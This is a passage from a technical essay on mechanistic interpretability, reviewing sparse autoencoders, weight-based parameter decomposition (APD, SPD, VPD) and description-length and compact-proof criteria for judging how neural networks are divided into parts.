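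There is less evidence on separately trained networks than on SAEs trained with different seeds, but the results are similar. An early study, which Li cites, compared neurons across such networks by the correlation between their activations. Some neurons matched a single neuron in the other network, while others matched only as groups that spanned a common subspace. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues in which SAE latents spanned similar spaces even in different language models.

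Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, varied both kinds of seed in small networks that solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. They trained three networks per equation and three SAEs per network. In each dictionary, they found the latent that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, and subtracted its contribution from the network's activations. The resulting change in the solution was 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space than when they did the same with components from principal component analysis or ICA. Matching latents by role in this way lets us compare networks even when we can't compare their directions. But it is a weak test of agreement, because Patil and colleagues chose the physical quantities in advance.

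Agreement of this kind makes it less likely that a part is an accident of one training run, but it could also arise because the networks learned from the same data. Korean text looks so different from English that a dictionary for almost any language model will probably contain a latent for it, whether or not the models process Korean in the same way. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Two networks can learn different methods for the same task, so a part that is missing from one may still be real in the other.

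## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

The structure that an SAE finds in activations comes partly from the network and partly from the data passing through it. Activations are also what a network's mechanisms act on, not the mechanisms themselves. Someone could know every direction in the activations of two consecutive layers and still not know how the network computes the second layer's activations from the first's. The weights determine that computation, which is the main argument for looking for the mechanisms in the weights.

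Braun and colleagues add that training changes only the weights, so it is natural to look for what a network has learned in its parameter vector θ. The full vector θ does everything the network does, a vector of zeros does nothing, and a vector in between could do part of what the network does. Such a vector could also span many neurons, attention heads and layers, so nobody has to decide in advance which of those boundaries a mechanism stays within.

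Some activation-based tools arguably do describe computation. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse latents, so it models the step between the two. But it is a new network, usually much wider than the layer it replaces, and it can reach the right output in ways the original could not. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that we would need a fairly clear idea of the computation's form before we could choose a suitable replacement. Parts that add up to θ avoid this problem, because any selection of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

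Dividing the weights does not by itself provide a criterion for the right decomposition, though. In Braun and colleagues' contrived example, the specialist networks and a remainder also add up to θ, but the specialist networks describe nothing. Dividing the weights also still depends on the data, because the input determines which parts of its weights the network uses.

### From APD to SPD

Three successive methods build on the idea that a network should not need all its mechanisms on every input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that component should not change the network's output on an input about tax law.

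Braun and colleagues introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD trains a set of vectors, each the same length as θ, to add up to θ. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each of these components contributes to the output. It keeps only the highest-scoring components, *k* per input on average, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output. A further penalty favours components whose weight matrices have low rank, meaning that they read from and write to few independent directions.

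Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three faults in APD. First, every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Second, somebody has to choose *k*, though nobody knows its right value for a real network, and APD works only for a narrow range of settings. Third, APD relies on gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change and can be a poor guide to the effect of removing something. For example, an attention head that puts nearly all its attention on one token barely reacts to a tiny change, but it may react strongly to a large one.

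Their own method, SPD, followed in June 2025 and uses the much smaller rank-one subcomponents. For the language model that SPD's successor decomposed, 10,000 full-length components would take about 280 billion numbers, while 38,912 rank-one subcomponents take about 121 million. SPD also drops *k* and the gradients. It learns to predict how much of each subcomponent it can remove on each input, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts.

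SPD recovered planted mechanisms in toy networks with less tuning than APD. But in one of these networks, APD had split an output matrix into about 100 components, one per input feature, while SPD found a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of *k*. Both methods look for simple parts that add up to the weights, with only a few in use on each input. These requirements alone did not determine the decomposition, which also depended on how to test whether a part is in use.

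SPD's test was too weak in larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when a decomposition was trained with random removals alone, an optimiser could identify permitted removals that made the output worse than random. Some subcomponents also seemed to serve two unrelated functions. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), dated April 2026, addresses both problems.

### VPD step by step

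VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent reads from its direction v and writes to its direction u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The sum is exact because Δ is defined as whatever the subcomponents leave out.

A second network then gives every subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 0 is a prediction that removing all or part of the subcomponent there won't change the output. An importance of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0.

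To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If *g* is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if *g* is 0.2, anything from 0.2 to 1. The original network then runs with the masked weights, and the KL divergence measures how far its predictions have moved. (The KL divergence is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they come apart.) For random masks, VPD draws every r independently. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts the r values to make the divergence as large as it can.

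Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses, which serve four requirements:

- The subcomponents should add up to the weights. One loss penalises the squared size of Δ, which could otherwise hold the whole matrix.
- The decomposition should be minimal, with as few important subcomponents on each input as possible. A second loss adds up *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so an importance of 0.01 costs 0.0001 at the start and 0.16 at the end.
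- The decomposition should be mechanistically faithful, meaning that every selection of subcomponents that includes the important ones gives the original output. Two losses cover this: the divergence under random masks and the divergence under adversarial masks.
- Each subcomponent should be simple. The restriction to rank one takes care of part of this, and the fifth loss penalises subcomponents that are important too often.

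The fifth loss, a frequency penalty, encourages splitting a rank-one piece that does two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. Splitting the piece would not improve minimality, because at least one of the halves would be important whenever the original was. But it would lower the frequency penalty, which is *s*·log₂(1 + *s*) for a subcomponent that is fully important at *s* positions. The penalty is 4,609 for one subcomponent with 512 positions and 4,099 in total for two with 256 positions each. Bushnaq and colleagues offer an argument from description length for the logarithm, but they say that they chose it largely because it worked.

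Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helped to decompose. It doesn't have to be interpretable, since it is only used to propose which parts to keep. But a well-chosen set of masks can produce the right output from the wrong parts, so VPD's training never rewards matching the output with only the important subcomponents switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a near-perfect score on that test would be trivial to achieve and would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the language model's computation.

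### One component for every input

An extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows why faithfulness has to cover every selection of parts. For each training input x, we make up a component that gives the right output on x and mark it as important only on x. We then add one last component, equal to θ minus all the others, and mark it as unimportant on every input. The components add up to θ, and on each training input only one is important and reproduces the output perfectly. But they amount to a lookup table, which we can build without looking inside the network and which doesn't help with new inputs.

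A very small network is enough to see what goes wrong. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity I, and suppose the data consist of the three inputs (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). For each input x, let the component be xxᵀ, which returns x when given x. Call these P₁, P₂ and P₃. The last component, P₄ = I − P₁ − P₂ − P₃, works out as −P₂. On the input (1, 0), only P₁ is supposed to matter:

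| Components switched on | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| P₁ only | (1, 0) |
| all four | (1, 0) |
| P₁ and P₂ | (1.36, 0.48) |
| P₁ and P₄ | (0.64, −0.48) |

A test that removes all the unimportant components together covers only the first row, and it detects no problem. The third and fourth rows show that P₂ and P₄ do affect this input. The test misses their effects only because they cancel.

To pass the stricter test, the lookup table would also have to mark P₂ and P₄ as important on (1, 0). Doing this for all three inputs gives ten important components instead of three. Now divide the identity into one piece for each coordinate. On (1, 0), the second piece reads zero, so it can be present at any strength without changing the output. Only (0.6, 0.8) needs both pieces, so the total is four. The lookup table had the fewest important components before the stricter test, but now it has many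 more than the division by coordinate.

The same reasoning explains why feature splitting should not occur in VPD. If VPD replaced a mechanism with many pieces, each for its own small set of inputs, the pieces would overlap, as P₁ and P₂ do. Masks would switch on several at once, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

Removability does not always determine a unique decomposition. If the inputs in the example pointed in all directions equally, both pieces would be important on nearly every input, whichever pair of perpendicular axes one chose. The identity would need two rank-one pieces, but nothing would determine which two. Bushnaq and colleagues saw this in the rank-50 matrix of their toy network, where the 50 subcomponents did not line up with any particular axes. They regard this as harmless because the subcomponents are always important together, so the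 real unit is the whole group.

The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains how a model closes a bracket and another explains how it chooses a pronoun. If the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, the two sets together still give the right output on both inputs, and researchers can keep adding sets until they cover the whole model. With the lookup table, adding the second set would make the output on the first input wrong.

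Bushnaq and colleagues saw this difference when they studied how a language model completes "< u , v" with a closing angle bracket. They found 14 subcomponents that predict the bracket when the rest are off, but the same 14 fail completely under adversarial masks. For the similar prediction two tokens earlier, after "u", they required robustness to adversarial masks and found 162 subcomponents. Removing two of the 14 from the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, so the smaller set does contain some of the parts that matter. But if the only test had been to switch everything else off, the set would have passed as the whole explanation.

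### Random masks and worst-case masks

Random masks would be enough with perfect reconstruction and unlimited samples, but in practice they can miss very large errors. Suppose that 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift a token's score by 0.001, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. Under random masks, the net shift is typically about 0.03, which hardly matters. Keeping every subcomponent that pushes the score up and removing every one that pushes it down gives a shift of 5, enough to overturn most predictions.

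Whether this counts against the decomposition depends on where the small shifts come from. If they come from artificial pieces that cancel, as in the lookup table, the failure is real. But a network that stores many circuits in superposition also has small shifts, because every idle circuit adds a little interference. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to count idle circuits as unimportant, since the network isn't really using them, but they can't do so if an adversary can choose any masks.

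They compromise by stopping the adversary from tailoring its masks to single inputs. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use one set of r values for a whole batch of text. Interference pushes in different directions on different inputs, so no single set can exploit it on all of them, but a systematic flaw, such as a pair of pieces that cancel, does damage on many inputs. During training, the r values instead carry over from one batch to the next, which takes less compute.

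This is a sensible way to separate the two cases, but the boundary between them isn't sharp. The result depends on the batch size and on how long the adversary searches, and neither has an obviously correct value.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on a subset of the Pile, a large text dataset. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices other than the embedding and unembedding into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were still live at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above zero, which is eight or nine per matrix, and each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

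The table gives the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) with different subcomponents switched on and Δ left out. The last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it first reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
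| only those with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only those with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row bears on the claim that 205 subcomponents account for the model's behaviour. The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12 per cent of its training, on its way to 2.71, so much of what it learned later is missing. The SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 did about as well by this measure, at 10 per cent, while replacing a single layer. The comparison favours VPD, which covers almost the whole network, but it is rough because the two models are very different.

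Adversarial masks gave much worse results. The adversary could change only subcomponents that VPD had marked as less than fully important, along with Δ:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model does far worse than guessing uniformly. It assigns almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. By the strict definition, the decomposition is not mechanistically faithful, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is less robust than they would like.

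They also say that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition is good enough if the removals somebody might want to perform, on the inputs they care about, are unlikely to fail. That standard is usable in engineering, but as a test of whether the parts are right, it has no threshold and gives different answers for different purposes. Suppose one decomposition needs 205 subcomponents per position and breaks at 160 steps, and another needs 400 and breaks at 1,000. The four requirements don't determine which is closer to the truth.

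Many of the subcomponents are interpretable. One in the second attention layer responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another responds to "it". Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model try to pick out the one text on which a part was not active. It did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with the latents of ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

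The results for attention are more informative. In the same layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser extent. The layer's largest query subcomponent has weights in all of these heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent did not. Dividing the layer by heads would split this behaviour among several of them, whereas VPD assigns most of it to one query subcomponent and the key subcomponent it interacts with.

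Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the direction that a single subcomponent writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples had the same effect with less disturbance elsewhere. They describe the edit as a preliminary proof of concept and say they picked the task because it suited the method.

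### A stable number of unstable parts

Of an SAE's settings, dictionary size most undermines the claim that its latents are a network's real parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once in a million tokens, which gives lower totals than their other definition. The live count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of their latents.

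This is an advantage because a researcher who makes the dictionary too large gets unused subcomponents instead of narrower ones, as the argument from removability predicts. The experiment does not show what happens when the dictionary is too small, because even the smallest run had room for almost three times as many subcomponents as it used. Other settings still matter, and the weight on the importance loss is among the most sensitive. If it is too high, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

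Runs can find similar numbers of parts without finding the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by comparing the directions that parts write in dictionaries of different sizes, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had more than one match in the larger one. In the smallest VPD run, only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents had more than one match in the largest. But VPD's subcomponents had low similarity between runs in general, so many of them may have had no match at all, and the test would miss any splitting in those.

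The comparison of random seeds suggests that this is a serious concern. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD and the transcoders with five seeds each. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and averaged the cosine similarities:

| What they compared across seeds | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
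| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their input directions multiplied by the similarity of their output directions. Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.5 on each have an overall similarity of 0.25. The result is far above chance but far below 0.7, the usual threshold for SAE latents.

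Different seeds might disagree because they find the same mechanism but split it differently, since a mechanism with several dimensions can be split into rank-one subcomponents along any axes. If so, grouping the subcomponents into full components should restore the agreement, but it raised the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not carefully tune a setting in the rule for merging subcomponents.

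The training objective may partly explain VPD's inconsistency. VPD has to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally have to match the activations at each layer. Transcoders trained to match the final output were about as inconsistent as VPD, possibly because there are more ways to match the output than to match the activations at every layer.

Two seeds can give different parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, and that faithfulness is a better goal than consistency. A consistent method can still be wrong, but their argument would be stronger if their decompositions held up better under adversarial masks. As things stand, there is no independent evidence that either seed's parts are mechanistically faithful.

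### Transcoders under matched objectives

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the loss rose. They tested per-layer transcoders, which predict one layer's output, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity. This held for three ways of counting active parts, including the total number of active parameters.

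The comparison was not quite fair, as they acknowledge, because only VPD had trained on the final output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's general lead disappeared. The outcome now depended on what each transcoder received as input. In one set-up, it reads the clean activations of the original model. In the other, it reads activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The numbers below are increases in loss, with the best result given where the training and the test match:

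| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| per-layer transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that had learned what its layer computes should do about equally well in both tests. The large gaps suggest that these transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors, or came to rely on there being no errors. VPD loses some accuracy in each test but does about equally well in both. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this loss as an expected consequence of faithfulness.

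It is less clear that dividing the weights is responsible. VPD is trained with random subsets of matrices masked, so its training includes conditions similar to both tests, while each transcoder was trained in only one of them. A transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions might also do well in both, and testing one would help separate the effect of the units from that of the training. Transcoders trained one layer at a time, always on clean activations, were already less brittle. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted them individually and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they inserted all four.

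### Adding weights and adding functions

Although the parts of the weights add up to the full weights, their separate outputs do not add up to the network's output, because of the nonlinear steps in between. For example, the small network whose two neurons read the stream through rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) can have its weight grid divided into a piece that responds to the sum of the stream's two numbers and a piece that responds to their difference. On the token (1, 0), the sum piece contributes (1.5, 1.5) to the neurons and the difference piece contributes (0.5, −0.5). Together they give (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. If each piece went through ReLU separately, the results would be (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0), which add up to (2, 1.5). The second neuron's value depends on both pieces together, so no description of either piece alone would predict it.

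A list of 205 active subcomponents therefore doesn't yet explain the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but they point out that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without also running the model. Their first measurements suggest that subcomponents interact more simply at the neurons than in the worst case, though they call this evidence far from definitive.

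Most of the evidence for and against these methods comes from the people who developed them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey co-wrote all three papers, and the VPD team trained the transcoders it used for comparison. The main outside challenge is to the methods' starting point, Braun and colleagues' view that a neuron-by-neuron description is needlessly long. Arora and colleagues have since found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to account for verb agreement. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this argument but don't answer it. The 200 neurons are not comparable to the 205 subcomponents, because the subcomponents have to reproduce every prediction of a much smaller model, while the neurons only have to preserve the gap between two verb forms. Running both methods on the same model and behaviour, with adversarial masks for both, would show how much shorter the description in terms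 of weights is.

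## The shortest description as the standard

The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the decomposition that takes the fewest bits to describe, counting both the parts in the dictionary and how they are used on each input. A sparsity penalty counts only the parts in use on each input.

Suppose a dataset has 1,024 activations, each a list of 16 8-bit numbers. Each activation is the sum of one direction from a group of 32 and one from another group of 32, and every pairing occurs once. Sending a dictionary of these 64 directions takes 64 × 128 bits. Picking one direction out of 32 takes 5 bits, so describing each activation takes another 10. The alternative is a lookup table with one latent per activation, and picking one of 1,024 latents also takes 10 bits.

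| Description | Active latents | Bits for the parts | Bits for their use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 directions | 2 | 8,192 | 10,240 | 18,432 |
| one latent per activation | 1 | 131,072 | 10,240 | 141,312 |
| plain list of activations | none | 0 | 131,072 | 131,072 |

The lookup table is the sparsest dictionary possible, yet it takes more bits than listing the activations without any dictionary.

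### SAEs chosen by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. They imagine sending activations to a friend within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active latents and their strengths for each activation. They drop the cost of the decoder because it becomes negligible when spread over enough data. That leaves a rough upper limit, per activation, of

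L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where D is the size of the dictionary and B the number of bits per strength. A published SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, comes to 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376. For the sparse extreme, they take one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and get 13,993.

The last figure is too high. In the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, one of the authors explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits for the index by 7. The formula adds the 7, which gives 2,006. That is still more than 1,405, but only because the dictionary covers every possible text, about 10⁶⁰² of them. A lookup table for an actual dataset of a billion tokens needs a billion latents, and the formula gives it only 37 bits per token. But the formula leaves out the bits needed to send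 the dictionary, and including them rules out the lookup table. Each latent takes 5,376 bits to send, so a table with one latent per token adds 5,376 bits per token, while the SAE's 25,000 latents add about 0.13.

To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a tolerance for the error, train SAEs of many sizes and sparsities that meet it, and round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows. They then replace the rough limit with the entropy of each latent's strengths, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need for that latent. They add up these entropies for each SAE and pick the one with the lowest total.

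They tried this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using about 5 bits per strength. A dictionary of intermediate size and sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents look like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Wider, sparser dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits from the dataset, and narrower, denser ones had small fragments. The strokes are an intuitive result, but the SAEs were trained on the images themselves, so the experiment is about finding structure in data and doesn't test whether a decomposition of a network is right.

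Description length can also discourage a latent for a combination of features. If a latent is either on or off, and is on for a fraction *p* of inputs, its entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Suppose features A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs, independently. With one latent for each feature, describing which are active takes 2 × H(0.1), or 0.938 bits per input. Adding a third latent for "A and B" lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. The third latent is therefore better by a sparsity penalty but worse by description length. If A and B occur together on 5 per cent of inputs instead of 1, the third latent reduces the description length to 0.859 bits and is better by both measures. But how often A and B coincide is a fact about the data, and a network could process them separately however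 often they do.

*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a forum post with an example from Gemma Scope, points out that one dictionary can reconstruct the same activations from different sets of latents with equal L0 and equal error. It suggests using description length to choose among them.

### Blocks of directions

An SAE can give a shorter description than other SAEs and still use the wrong kind of part. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used description length in *Structuring Sparsity* to compare single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on and off together. A block can represent a feature with several dimensions, such as a circle. The description length they calculated for each activation of the vision network DINOv3 has four terms: which blocks are active, the coordinates within them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

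Blocks make the first term much smaller. Specifying which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 148 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same number of directions and active strengths needs about 600 bits to specify which 64 of its 16,384 latents are active. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they need more coordinates. Fel and colleagues found that the total was lowest with two to four dimensions per block, and that blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tested. When they allowed blocks up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

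This is decent evidence that many of DINOv3's features are not single directions. Reconstruction error alone could not have shown this, because error falls whenever blocks get larger, so the largest blocks would always score best. The best block size shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew, so the result is a range of block sizes and not a fixed property of the network.

The tolerance matters as well. Fel and colleagues set it by degrading DINOv3's activations until its performance suffered. Classification and segmentation tolerated a loss of 20 per cent of the variance, but depth estimation tolerated only about 10. Blocks gave the shorter description at both levels, but other comparisons may depend on the level. One SAE might give the shorter description at a loose tolerance and another at a tight one. An *Interpretability as Compression* author, when asked, expected this to happen, though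 the team had not tested it rigorously.

### When two subcomponents count as one

A single mechanism may need several of VPD's rank-one subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues group the subcomponents by looking for the lowest total of

s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂ k + αr₂) + … + s_k(log₂ k + αr_k)

Here k is the number of groups, each *s* is the number of token positions where a group is important, and each *r* is the group's rank. A group is important wherever any of its members is. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name a group to a reader who already has the whole dictionary. The term α*r* stands for the length of the message needed to send the group's weights to a reader who has no dictionary and wants an explanation of one input. α sets how much the second reader counts.

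Take two rank-one subcomponents that are each important at *s* positions, and let *co* be the fraction of one's positions at which the other is important too. Kept apart, they cost 2*s*(log₂ k + α). Merged, they form a group of rank 2 that is important at (2 − *co*)*s* positions. If k is large, so that one group fewer hardly changes log₂ k, the merged group costs (2 − *co*)*s*(log₂ k + 2α). Merging is cheaper when

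α < *co*/(1 − *co*) × log₂(k)/2

With k = 1,024, log₂ k is 10. For a pair with *co* = 0.8, the threshold is 4 × 5 = 20, and for a pair with *co* = 0.2, it is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If α is 1, both pairs merge. If α is 10, only the first does, and if α is 25, neither does. The chosen α thus decides what counts as one part. (The formula that Bushnaq and colleagues print for the change in cost uses the positions where *both* members are important. Taken literally, it would make every merger worthwhile, so anyone reimplementing the method should use the positions where either is.)

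The choice of α has to reflect a preference about how coarse the parts should be, because neither counting real bits nor setting α to 0 gives useful groups. A rank-one piece of one of the model's 768 × 768 matrices has 1,536 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 8 bits each. With α that large and k = 1,024, two subcomponents merge only if *co* is above about 0.9996. With α = 0, any overlap is enough for them to merge.

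The threshold also depends on the rest of the network. At α = 25, a pair with *co* = 0.8 stays separate when there are 1,024 groups but merges when there are 10,000, where the threshold is about 26.6. The count is based only on importance at the same position, so it gives no reason to merge two halves of a mechanism that work on different tokens.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Another approach is to measure the length of an argument about the network. Anyone can prove how accurate a model is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different seed to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the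 largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer one less than it, then copies what it attends to.

A proof has to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Wherever it relies on an explanation instead of running the model, it assumes that the unexplained parts take the values that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues approximate its length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee:

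| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| run all 16.8 million inputs | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof divides the model into a circuit that sets the attention, a circuit that copies, and a direct path from input to output. This lets it cover every input by checking only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so they can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case. They are another 16 times shorter but guarantee much less.

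Accuracy and length trade off, so one explanation is clearly better than another only if it gives a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length, or the same guarantee with a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. They also make errors harder to hide, because whatever the explanation leaves out must be harmless in the worst case, not just on average.

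Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the measure tracks understanding. Some of their proofs approximate the attention circuit by a rank-one matrix. These proofs gave tighter guarantees for models where the approximation was closer, even with proof length held fixed. In the clearest case, the closeness of the approximation explained 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

But the guarantee also depends on how clever the proof is. One trick for bounding a sum separates the average of a term from its variation before taking worst cases. Without it, the sub-cubic guarantee in the table falls from 0.702 to 0.349, with about the same number of operations. The trick works because some parts of the model barely vary with one of their inputs, so using it takes some understanding of the model. Still, two people with the same decomposition could get very different scores because one is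 better at proving inequalities.

Small errors are a harder problem. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention circuit separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The real errors mostly don't accumulate, but there may be no short reason why. A correct explanation of the mechanism would then have no short proof, and would wrongly score worse on this measure. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases.

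Writing proofs by hand also limits the approach to tiny models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of latents. The main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything about the full model, but the bounds for a single MLP layer are informative.

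Much of the error comes from latents that interact. The proof treats each neuron as if only its largest latent mattered, but in an ordinary crosscoder that latent supplies on average 30 per cent of the total. Adding a penalty during training raised its share to 60 per cent while barely worsening reconstruction. Two crosscoders can therefore reconstruct the activations about equally well but differ greatly in how much they help with a proof, so proofs are a more demanding test than reconstruction. The same work cites a study of networks that learn group operations, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee at the same length.

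### Dependence on the code

A description's length in bits is meaningful only relative to a code. The best-known defence of description length against this objection comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. That length depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, the lengths for any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the size of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

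The constant is the same for every string, so it becomes unimportant if the strings are long enough and the gap between the description lengths grows with the data. In a fixed comparison, the constant can be larger than the gap. Describing the 64 directions takes 122,880 fewer bits (15 kilobytes) than describing the lookup table, but an interpreter can easily be longer than that. In a language designed around the lookup table, the table could have the shorter description.

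Researchers use restricted codes rather than general-purpose languages, and with restricted codes the difference between two bit counts can grow with every input. Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropies of the latents as if each latent were encoded separately. A joint code also uses the fact that some latents never occur together. The table compares the two codes in bits per input, excluding the bits needed to describe the dictionary. The first two rows use the parent and child from the toy model of absorption, which are present on 25 and 5 per cent of inputs. The last two use the coloured shapes, with all nine combinations equally likely.

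| Latents | Coded separately | Coded jointly |
|---|---|---|
| parent and child | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| child absorbs parent | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| three colours, three shapes | 5.51 | 3.17 |
| nine combinations | 4.53 | 3.17 |

With separate coding, minimising description length leads to the same two mistakes as the sparsity penalty. Ayonrinde and colleagues address the first by sending the child's latent only when the parent's is on. This reduces the correct pair to 0.99 bits, but a code can also reduce the absorbed pair to 0.99 bits, because its two latents are never on together. Such ties occur whenever each set of latents can be worked out from the other, since both sets then carry the same information and their best joint codes are equally long. Any difference in total length must then come from the dictionary. For the colours and shapes, a dictionary of six directions is shorter than one of nine,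 but parent and child need two directions either way.

An unrestricted search for the shortest description would not produce a decomposition, because GPT-2's weights and the input text are enough to recompute every activation exactly. The text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE's approximation of a single layer, and the sender transmits the weights only once. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such descriptions by requiring that people can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. The requirement is reasonable, but much of the choice of parts then depends on a rule about which descriptions to allow, and description length only ranks the allowed ones.

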